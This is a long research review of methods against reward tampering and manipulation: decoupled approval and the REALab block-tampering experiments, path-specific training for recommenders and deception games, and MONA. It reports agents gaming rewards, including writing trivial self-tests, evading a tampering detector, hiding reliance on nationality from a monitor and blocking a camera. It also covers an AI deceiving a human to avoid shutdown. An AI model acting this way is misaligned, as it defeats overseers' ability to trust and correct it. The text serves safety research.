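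The agent can instead treat what people say as evidence about a fixed reward function that it cannot observe, which avoids the imagined history. The designer then has to specify how people's words and actions reflect what they want, including after the agent has influenced them. Both approaches can also leave the agent with an incentive to obtain more information, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

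Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation because developers want to be able to correct a system after deploying it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest making the agent plan as though its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to resist if the user replaces that process.

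### Rating one action while taking another

Decoupled approval needs neither a frozen function nor an imagined history. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from training on approval, in which a supervisor rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent therefore maximises the rating at each step and does not add up later ones. It can still tamper if the action it takes changes the rating of that same action. Decoupled approval breaks this link as follows:

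1. The agent observes the state *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy and, separately, a query *k* from the same policy. The two may coincide by chance.
3. It takes the action *a* in the environment.
4. The supervisor rates *k*, as a possible action in state *s*. The rating passes through a channel that *a* may have corrupted.
5. Training makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating. It does not use the rating to reinforce *a*.

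Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the supervisor's true rating, and suppose that the action taken leads to a state that adds an error *c* to whatever rating arrives. A policy-gradient update multiplies the rating by the direction that makes *k* more likely, ∇log π(*k*|*s*). Because *a* and *k* are independent draws, so are *c* and *k*, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]$$

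$$\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]=\sum_k\nabla\pi(k|s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The error therefore drops out, and on average the agent learns as though nobody had touched the ratings.

Suppose an assistant can either work or press a button. Its supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing at 0, but pressing adds 10 to any rating that arrives. The assistant currently does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so it learns to press. With decoupling, the supervisor rates a query action chosen independently of the action taken, so half of the ratings for each query arrive with 10 extra points. Queries about working average 6 and queries about pressing average 5, so training favours working by the correct margin of 1.

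This result depends on the corruption being the same for every query, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. An example would be a chatbot persuading its user that flattery is good service. Suppose that pressing the button adds 10 points only to queries about pressing. If the assistant presses with probability *p*, those queries average 10*p*, while queries about working average 1. Training favours pressing once *p* passes 0.1 and discourages it below that, which fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work while such actions are rare.

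Decoupling also fails if the agent can overwrite every rating with the same number, because the ratings then carry no information. It makes the supervisor's job harder too, because the supervisor has to judge what an action would have led to without seeing it happen.

### The REALab experiments

To test the method, the same researchers built *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulator in which an agent can physically interfere with its feedback. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional world. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, and pushing the other corrupts every later reading as well. The blocks represent a person, and moving them represents changing that person's preferences or reports.

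In the main task the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and collect a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value in the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the supervisor had written. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

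| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
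| Ordinary rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to step-by-step approval. An agent trained that way did not seek out the blocks, but it threw or carried them when its route to the apples passed near them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients the rate fell to that of an agent that could gain nothing from the blocks. The Q-learning version needs a correction because it updates its estimates for common queries more often than for rare ones. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

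The detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The evidence for decoupling is narrower. Each result averages only two training runs, although tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. The approval was unusually good because it came from a network that already knew how to do the task. The agent tampered by moving a block, which shifts whichever rating the block holds. A person can instead come to favour one particular kind of behaviour, and the guarantee fails in that case.

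### The baselines and the assumption they share

Each design replaces the real course of the reward process with one that the action under evaluation cannot affect. Farquhar and colleagues match the designs to the baselines for path-specific objectives:

| Design | Baseline | Condition specific to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Fixed state: today's reward function | The function affects the world only through the agent's choices |
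| Frozen preference model | Fixed state: the user's preferences as first modelled | The model does not reflect earlier manipulation |
| Counterfactual or uninfluenceable reward | Policy baseline: a harmless default policy | The agent can estimate what people would have said |
| Decoupled approval | Policy baseline: another draw from the agent's own policy | Corruption affects all queries equally |

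Decoupled approval differs from the other methods because its baseline depends on the agent's current policy, which Farquhar and colleagues generally advise against. This dependence does no harm here as long as the corruption adds the same amount to every query, since that never changes which query scores best.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that all these designs also assume a stable reward process, one the agent is unlikely to damage by accident, and that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. They consider it reasonable for a reward program that designers can isolate from the agent's work. Even in REALab, though, the agent with a secure reward channel disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes without gaining anything. A person who reads the agent's answers all day is much harder to isolate than a program.

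A search of one preprint server for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of decoupled approval on a language model. The closest method it found was *MONA* (2025), which also trains each step on an overseer's approval. Reward hacking returned in MONA when the overseer computed that approval from simulated outcomes.

Applying decoupling to a chatbot raises a difficulty that the blocks did not. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it. The supervisor must therefore read the proposed answer to rate a query, and a misleading answer can raise its own rating even if the chatbot never sends it to a user. The chatbot can still earn reward by misleading the supervisor through the query, although decoupling removes the reward for corrupting the supervisor through the action taken.

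## Tests of path-specific training in recommendation and deception games

Researchers have tested path-specific training on a simulated recommender and on two small games in which an agent can gain by deceiving another player. In the recommender, the training slowed the change in the simulated users' tastes but did not stop it. In both games it removed the incentive to deceive, but in one it also removed the agent's only reason to tell the other player anything.

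### A recommender that changes its own audience

The simulated recommender comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by attracting some kinds of user and driving others away. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, which raises the recommender's accuracy without improving its ability to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own input data by making crashes rarer.

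Farquhar and colleagues used a slightly modified version with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and an interest in each type of article. One step runs as follows:

1. The simulator draws ten users, favouring the more loyal types.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, picks a type of article for each user.
3. The user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article.
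4. A click raises the loyalty of that user type. Whether or not the user clicks, their interest in what they were shown rises by 0.003, and the simulator rescales the ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.
5. The network adjusts its weights to predict clicks better.

By this rule, a user who starts out equally interested in everything clicks on any article with a probability of about 0.32. After the recommender has shown them one subject 200 times, these small increases have raised the probability to about 0.73 for that subject, while it has fallen to about 0.23 for each of the others.

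Twenty recommenders run side by side for 2,000 steps, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, a procedure called population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best.

This selection rewards a recommender for changing its users, whereas the network's own learning is based only on the present click and gives no credit for making later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, because it exists but the learner does not act on it. Selection can reveal the incentive, because a recommender that has already made its users predictable will score better when recommenders are compared.

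They demonstrated this with a simpler test, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 now but lowers it by 1 at the next step. An agent trained only on its present reward should therefore defect, and cooperation is a sign that it is acting to improve its future circumstances. Agents with ordinary training almost always defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection, even though the rewards were the same.

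In the recommender, selection made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, recommenders under selection changed their users less than those without it, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues put the path-specific objective into the score that decides which recommenders to copy. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, and tried all three baselines. With the fixed baseline, they scored recommendations as though users still had their initial interests. With the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have developed under a recommender that picks articles at random. With the state baseline, they assumed that each user comes to like their favourite subject slightly more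 at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Computing the new score added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' interests still drifted, although the new score did not reward a recommender for making users more predictable. The remaining drift came from the rule that users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite subjects, which strengthens those interests.

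A recommender that picked articles at random also caused some drift in users' interests. It was untrained and so had no incentive to cause drift, which supports the view that the drift is a side effect. Users' interests in this simulation are not stable in the sense used by Farquhar and colleagues, who claim that their method is safe only when the delicate state is stable.

More path-specific training would not remove this drift. A designer who wanted less drift would have to do something else, such as show each user a wider range of subjects and accept fewer clicks. It is also unclear whether less drift is better for users, since Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to know which preferences people ought to have.

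### Why swapping users did not help

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, in which each learner moves to the next copy of the environment at every step. If a recommender makes its users predictable, the next recommender to serve them gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals.

Swapping worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, where it reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also helped with Q-learning, which can lead agents to cooperate even without selection. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees the rewards for cooperating twice or defecting twice, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. From a starting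 point chosen to bring out this error, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time without swapping, and none did with it.

In the recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under selection. Farquhar and colleagues found that with swapping, users' interests drifted less at first but more by the end. A network trained on different users at every step learns slowly, so early on it repeats people's favourite subjects less. But the variety also keeps it from overfitting to one audience, so it eventually becomes more accurate, and accurate recommendations change interests faster.

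Swapping weakens the incentive to manipulate users but doesn't remove it, because each recommender returns to the same copy of the users after a full rotation and can then benefit from its own earlier influence. The copies also start out identical but grow apart, so a different copy soon stops being a good guide to how a recommender's own users would have developed without it.

### Penalising the shift itself

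Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty on preference shifts could also limit side effects. It relies on their user model, a network that learns from past interactions to estimate each user's current preferences. An assumed formula converts the estimate into a probability for each possible choice. Training improves the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones.

They forecast a new recommender's effect by simulating its interactions with a user. At each step, the recommender makes an offer, and they draw the user's choice from the network's prediction and add both to the user's history. They also describe a way to estimate what users preferred before earlier recommenders influenced them.

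The penalised recommender earns the sum of three scores for each item a user chooses, based on how well the item suits the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random recommender. Moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy raises the first score but tends to lower the other two. This weakens the incentive to shift users' tastes but doesn't remove it, because the first score still rewards ordinary engagement. The score for initial preferences also gives the recommender some reason to keep users' preferences from changing, which Carroll and colleagues say would be undesirable as a goal in itself.

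They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable in two regions of the space of possible preferences. "Myopic" in the table means that the recommender maximised only its immediate score, while the long-term recommenders used reinforcement learning:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
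| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one of the predictable regions. The items it showed them would have had almost no appeal to them at the start. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, although it did not plan ahead.

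The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss. The rise in the total from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total. Their plots of users' preferences are more persuasive, since they show users staying closer to their initial preferences and to those they would have had under a random recommender. But random recommendations also moved users towards the other predictable region, so they are not a neutral baseline.

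A company could not safely experiment on real users in this way, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on their learned model of the users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly and estimated the penalised recommender's score closely, at 15.15, but its estimate for the more harmful, unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true score. A developer could use such a model to compare designs but should be careful about using it to decide whether one design is safe enough.

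### Two games about deception

Sahbane and colleagues used the 2023 definition of deception to compare path-specific training with another remedy, called shielding.

In one of their games, described earlier, S is strong with probability 0.9 and T wants to attack only a weak S. If S always defends, it earns 3 points when strong and 2 when weak, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest S retreats when weak, so T attacks and S earns only 1 point, which lowers its average to 2.8.

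Sahbane and colleagues trained S with a path-specific objective by removing the arrow from S's decision to T's decision. S could then affect only the point it gets for defending when strong or retreating when weak, so it learned to be honest. In the real game, this honesty lowers S's average score by 0.1 points. T earns 1 point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, so T's average score rises from 0.9 to 1.

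Honesty can reduce an agent's reward by much more than this. In a game that Ward and colleagues analysed in 2022, a human decides whether to shut down an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. The AI gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 point for helping if it is aligned, or for not helping if it is unaligned, and loses 1 point for doing the opposite. An AI that always helps never gets shut down and averages 10 points. An honest AI averages only 1, because the human shuts it down whenever it is unaligned. Cutting the path through the human's decision would still make honesty the best policy, because only the 1 point for helping or not helping would count. But a company that judged the AI by its total reward would see a 90% drop.

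Sahbane and colleagues' other game shows a more serious weakness. S sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to T, who tries to bet on the right number. S usually earns reward only if T bets correctly. One time in ten, S would earn more if T bet on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). Without a remedy, S reports truthfully nine times out of ten and lies on the tenth. T still does best by trusting the reports.

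All of S's reward here depends on influencing T. Once training removes that path, every report is equally good for S, so S learns nothing. If S reported at random and T kept trusting it, T would bet wrongly two times out of three, even though S would gain nothing by misleading T.

Shielding avoids this by ruling out only deceptive policies:

1. The designer supplies a policy known to be safe, such as always reporting the truth.
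2. The algorithm computes a policy that would earn more.
3. A checker goes through every possible situation and tests whether S would deceive T in any of them.
4. If it finds no deception, the new policy replaces the old one. Otherwise S keeps the old one.

Sahbane and colleagues report only whether each agent was deceptive and whether its policy was optimal. The averages for the attack game below follow from its payoffs. Those for the betting game assume that a correct bet earns S 1 point and the profitable wrong bet 2, and that the path-specific agent reports at random:

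| Training | Attack game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Deceptive, 2.9 | Deceptive, 1.1 |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, 2.8 | Not deceptive, 0.4 |
| Shielding | Honest, 2.8 | Honest, 1.0 |

Sahbane and colleagues conclude that shielding tends to earn more reward, but they base this on one tie and one win. They also tested shielding under ideal conditions, where the checker had access to the truth in every situation, could correctly predict T's responses, and had few enough situations to test them all. The researchers say that such a search may be impossible in larger problems, and that they don't know whether the algorithm will generally find a good safe policy.

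An imperfect checker would be riskier. Shielding leaves the reward for deception in place, so training could settle on whatever the checker misses, as happened with the detector in REALab. A path-specific objective doesn't need a checker, but it needs a cut that leaves useful communication intact, and the betting game has no such cut.

Neither path-specific training nor the shield is meant to prevent misunderstandings that the agent does not intend. In the side-effect example from Ward and colleagues, an AI earns a point for predicting a diamond's position in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault, and is right half the time. A plain answer would have told them, but it would have earned the AI nothing. Because the AI's reward doesn't depend on the human's guess, path-specific training has no path to remove and would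 change nothing. The shield would not block the AI's answer either, because the AI does not intend to influence the guess.

### From known rules to real platforms

The experimenters wrote the rules of all these environments, so they knew every arrow in the causal diagram. On a real platform, designers can easily miss one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, even after it ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from how people behaved during the campaign. A diagram of that platform would need an arrow from the campaign to later recommendations. Without that arrow, a forecast of how users would have developed under a default policy could easily be wrong.

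A recommender can also narrow what it shows even when it gains nothing from changing its users. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), a language model learned to recommend products from the ratings of a frozen scoring model, a design similar to the frozen preference models described earlier. When the scoring model ranked a catalogue of beauty products, it put 3,407 different items in first place across the test users, but the language model trained on its ratings recommended far fewer. Training on random rewards left the number of different items almost unchanged, so training alone did not cause the narrowing. The paper's subtitle, "The Part That Does Not Depend on the User", identifies the problem. Some products score well with almost everyone, and the language model can earn reward by recommending those. If people come to like what they see, as in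 the simulation of Krueger and colleagues, showing everyone the same few products will change their tastes even though the scoring model is frozen.

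## Training each step on an overseer's approval instead of later outcomes

A path-specific objective requires the designer to decide in advance which state is delicate and to know how the agent's actions affect it. A blunter approach is to give an action no credit for any later reward. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a future reward, whether by changing a user's tastes, tampering with the reward program or doing something nobody thought of. Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer forecasts how much each action will help later, and the forecast becomes part of that action's reward.

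### Hacks that take more than one step

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is about to rate its answer. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can react to.

Suppose a chatbot spends a week encouraging a lonely user to depend on it, and afterwards gets better ratings for the same answers. If each reply is a step, the replies during that week don't have to earn good ratings themselves. Training rewards the strategy only because it credits those early replies with the later ratings.

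*MONA* predicts that multi-step hacks will be much harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations unlike any that people have experienced, where they can't tell whether a high reward reflects good work.

### The two objectives

At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

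$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\,\right]$$

MONA favours the action with the highest reward at that step alone:

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the instantaneous reward, which the task gives for the action itself, and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can record whole episodes as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on the individual steps.

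The two-day version of the invented news app shows the difference. As before, the app will serve the user's existing taste tomorrow whatever it does today. Suppose that, as a third choice, it can also show a background article today that earns only 4 clicks but helps the user follow tomorrow's stories, which then earn 7 clicks.

| Choice today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary return | Overseer's forecast for tomorrow | MONA reward |
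|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing taste | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Narrow content | 3 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Background article | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Under ordinary training, the app learns to recommend narrow content. Under MONA, it learns to recommend the background article, because the overseer can see why the article would help and sees no such reason for narrow content. The overseer doesn't have to recognise that narrow content manipulates the user. If the reward included no approval, the app would recommend whatever matches the user's existing taste, which earns the most clicks today.

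### Which incentives remain

*MONA* analyses the method using Everitt and colleagues' criterion that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a directed path runs from its action, through that variable, to something that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Each of these states leads to a reward that counts towards the return, so the agent can have an incentive to control all the later states and rewards.

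Training a MONA agent maximises only the instantaneous reward and the approval for the present action. The action still affects later states, but those states lead only to later rewards, which are not part of the objective. The theorem therefore allows an incentive to influence the immediate result of the action, its instantaneous reward and its approval, but rules out an incentive to influence anything later.

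The incentive to influence the approval matters because an agent can raise its approval by misleading the overseer about what the action will achieve. The proof also assumes that the overseer decides on the approval without looking at what happens afterwards. If later events influenced the approval, the diagram would need an arrow from those events to the approval, and the path would return.

The theorem covers only the training of a single agent. If developers trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best return, this selection could bring the incentive back, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

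### How a myopic agent can act with foresight

Reinforcement learning usually produces foresight by passing later rewards back to the actions that led to them, so the agent can discover plans that no person would understand. *MONA* calls this foresight via optimisation. Its method removes this kind of foresight and relies on foresight via reward, where the person who sets the reward has already taken the future into account. A language model may also have some foresight before this training begins, since it can write a coherent paragraph after being trained only to predict the next word.

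If the approval for an action equals the return from taking it and then letting an expert take over, an agent trained on that approval will do at least as well as the expert. It may do better, whereas an imitator could only match the expert. At the last step, the agent picks the action with the highest reward, so it does no worse than the expert. One step earlier, it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. Since its own last step is at least as good as the expert's, it again does no worse. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the agent's whole return is at least as high as the expert's.

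If the expert is the best possible policy, the MONA agent is also optimal, in the sense that it maximises the reward as given, hacks included. If an overseer forecast 9 clicks after narrow content and approved it on that basis, narrow content would get a MONA reward of 12, and the app would push it as an ordinary agent would. MONA is safer than ordinary training only when the overseer withholds approval from hacks, either because they don't foresee the reward or because they object to how the agent gets it.

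### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to solve short Python problems described in ordinary language. The agent first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the output a correct program should give, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The agent earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. It could therefore make the second step easy by writing trivial tests in the first. This setup imitates situations in which people judge a system partly on evidence that the system itself provides.

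Gemini was already so good at such problems that there was little for training to improve, so the team instructed it to act as a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems, ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the program later earned.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality held-out tests.

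The ordinary agent's tests showed signs of the hack before the scores did. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing competent programs. But for a problem about changing the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

This result depended partly on the judge. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Filan, Lindner agreed that a judge who looked only at correctness would score trivial tests about as highly as thorough ones. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but with such a judge it would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough ones. Lindner thinks the language model that scored the tests probably also slightly preferred thorough ones, as a person might, though the team did not run the experiment with a judge that scored only correctness.

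### Loan decisions with a monitor

In the second experiment, the same model decided on invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A monitor, which was another copy of the model, penalised the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality.

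The team built the data so that using nationality would earn more reward. Every applicant who should be accepted was Welsh and every other applicant was English, so nationality gave the correct answer 100% of the time. Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses was correct 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

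Over five runs with each method, the ordinary agent scored well above that limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To check why, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions still depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

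The monitor's penalty may have had less effect than intended. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. The team thinks the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make an agent rely on forbidden information in a way that a monitor misses, but it is weak evidence that a monitor's penalties teach an agent to hide this reliance.

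The task also made it easier for MONA to do well. Its agent was not rewarded for writing a summary that would help with the decision, but Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat whatever seemed relevant. He would expect MONA to do worse with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary included what mattered.

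### Blocking the camera

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, the team used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

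Here the team could calculate the agent's best plan for any horizon, meaning the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval for each action equalled the reward that a well-behaved policy, which puts in a single box and stops, would go on to collect. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because that policy would not have taken advantage of the blocked camera.

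With a horizon of 1, the agent put in one box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. When the team changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent began to hack only at longer horizons. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest hack takes could choose a horizon just below that number, but nobody knows the number for a real system.

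A longer horizon does not always make an agent more capable or less safe. In an example that Lindner described to Filan, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. In the same way, the first move of a hack may happen to look best to a short-sighted agent. The team found no assumptions it was happy with that would rule this out, so MONA has no general guarantee of safety.

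These experiments are demonstrations in settings the team designed to make ordinary training go wrong. In another environment, two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried to coordinate but went back to competing. They also competed under MONA, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner also acknowledged to Filan that nobody would build a real coding agent the way the team did in the first experiment.

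### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could forecast better by letting someone else finish the task and seeing how it turns out. *MONA* tested this with the loans. A frozen model, which training did not change, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval score. The agent was no longer setting up its own later decision, so one might expect the hack to disappear.

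The problem came back when the agent learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. Changing the nationality label again exposed this. In the causal diagram, a path now ran from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. Freezing the model kept it from adapting to the agent but didn't stop the agent from learning to influence its decisions. Decoupled approval also aims to separate an action from its feedback, but there the supervisor rates an action that the agent has not taken.

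A related test helps explain the ordinary agent's behaviour in the loan task. Early in the agent's training, a frozen model that read the agent's summaries earned nearly as much reward as the agent. At that stage, the hack needed little coordination between the two steps, so it was close to a single-step hack. The gap widened as the agent got better at using its own summaries. Myopic training removes the reward for that coordination, but approval that depends on the frozen model's decision still rewards the simpler hack.

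The team ranks the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent learns only steps whose use the overseer can see |
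| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | It may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

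The team thinks asking the overseer to predict how useful an action will be is often the right choice, and it used that kind of approval in its main experiments. The frozen model stood in for an overseer who finishes the task. In hindsight feedback, raters see a simulated outcome before they judge an answer. This goes against the team's advice because it allows outcomes to affect the reward.

Rewarding individual steps is not enough if training also adds later rewards to earlier steps. In both language-model tasks, the ordinary agents received a reward for their first step, but training added the later reward to it. Developers often call step-by-step rewards "process supervision" whether or not training adds them up, so the term alone does not show which incentives an agent has.

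### Noisy and learned approval

Real overseers make mistakes, so the team added random noise to the approval in the camera task. A fully myopic agent then performed the intended behaviour less reliably. Letting it look further ahead made up for the noise, and even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Lindner told Filan that the usable range was fairly wide, roughly 5 to 15 steps. Noise raises the lower end of this range but not the upper end, because the agent still needs the same number of steps to profit from blocking the camera. With very noisy approval, the agent hacked more than it did with no approval.

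Random noise is a mild test because it is as likely to discourage the first step of a hack as to encourage it, whereas people's errors tend to go in one direction. For example, if an overseer consistently overrates confident answers, every update pushes the agent toward giving them. Lindner expects MONA's protection to hold under most such biases but considers this an open question.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

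| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and for ideal approval come from data the original team released. Heath confirmed that the data show the published contrast but did not reproduce it by training new agents at full length. The learned-approval result comes from a new run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once.

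The agent with learned approval did neither the intended task nor the hack about 88% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is little evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hack back.

### Manipulation within a single step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, for example, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input with its expected output. The team removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs. MONA is meant to make this kind of patch unnecessary for multi-step hacks.

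Sycophancy is a more serious case. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because it optimises one response at a time. If thumbs-up ratings of individual answers made GPT-4o sycophantic, switching to MONA would not have helped. MONA could help with a chatbot that cultivates a user's dependence over many replies, as long as the overseer doesn't approve of those replies for the loyalty they will bring.

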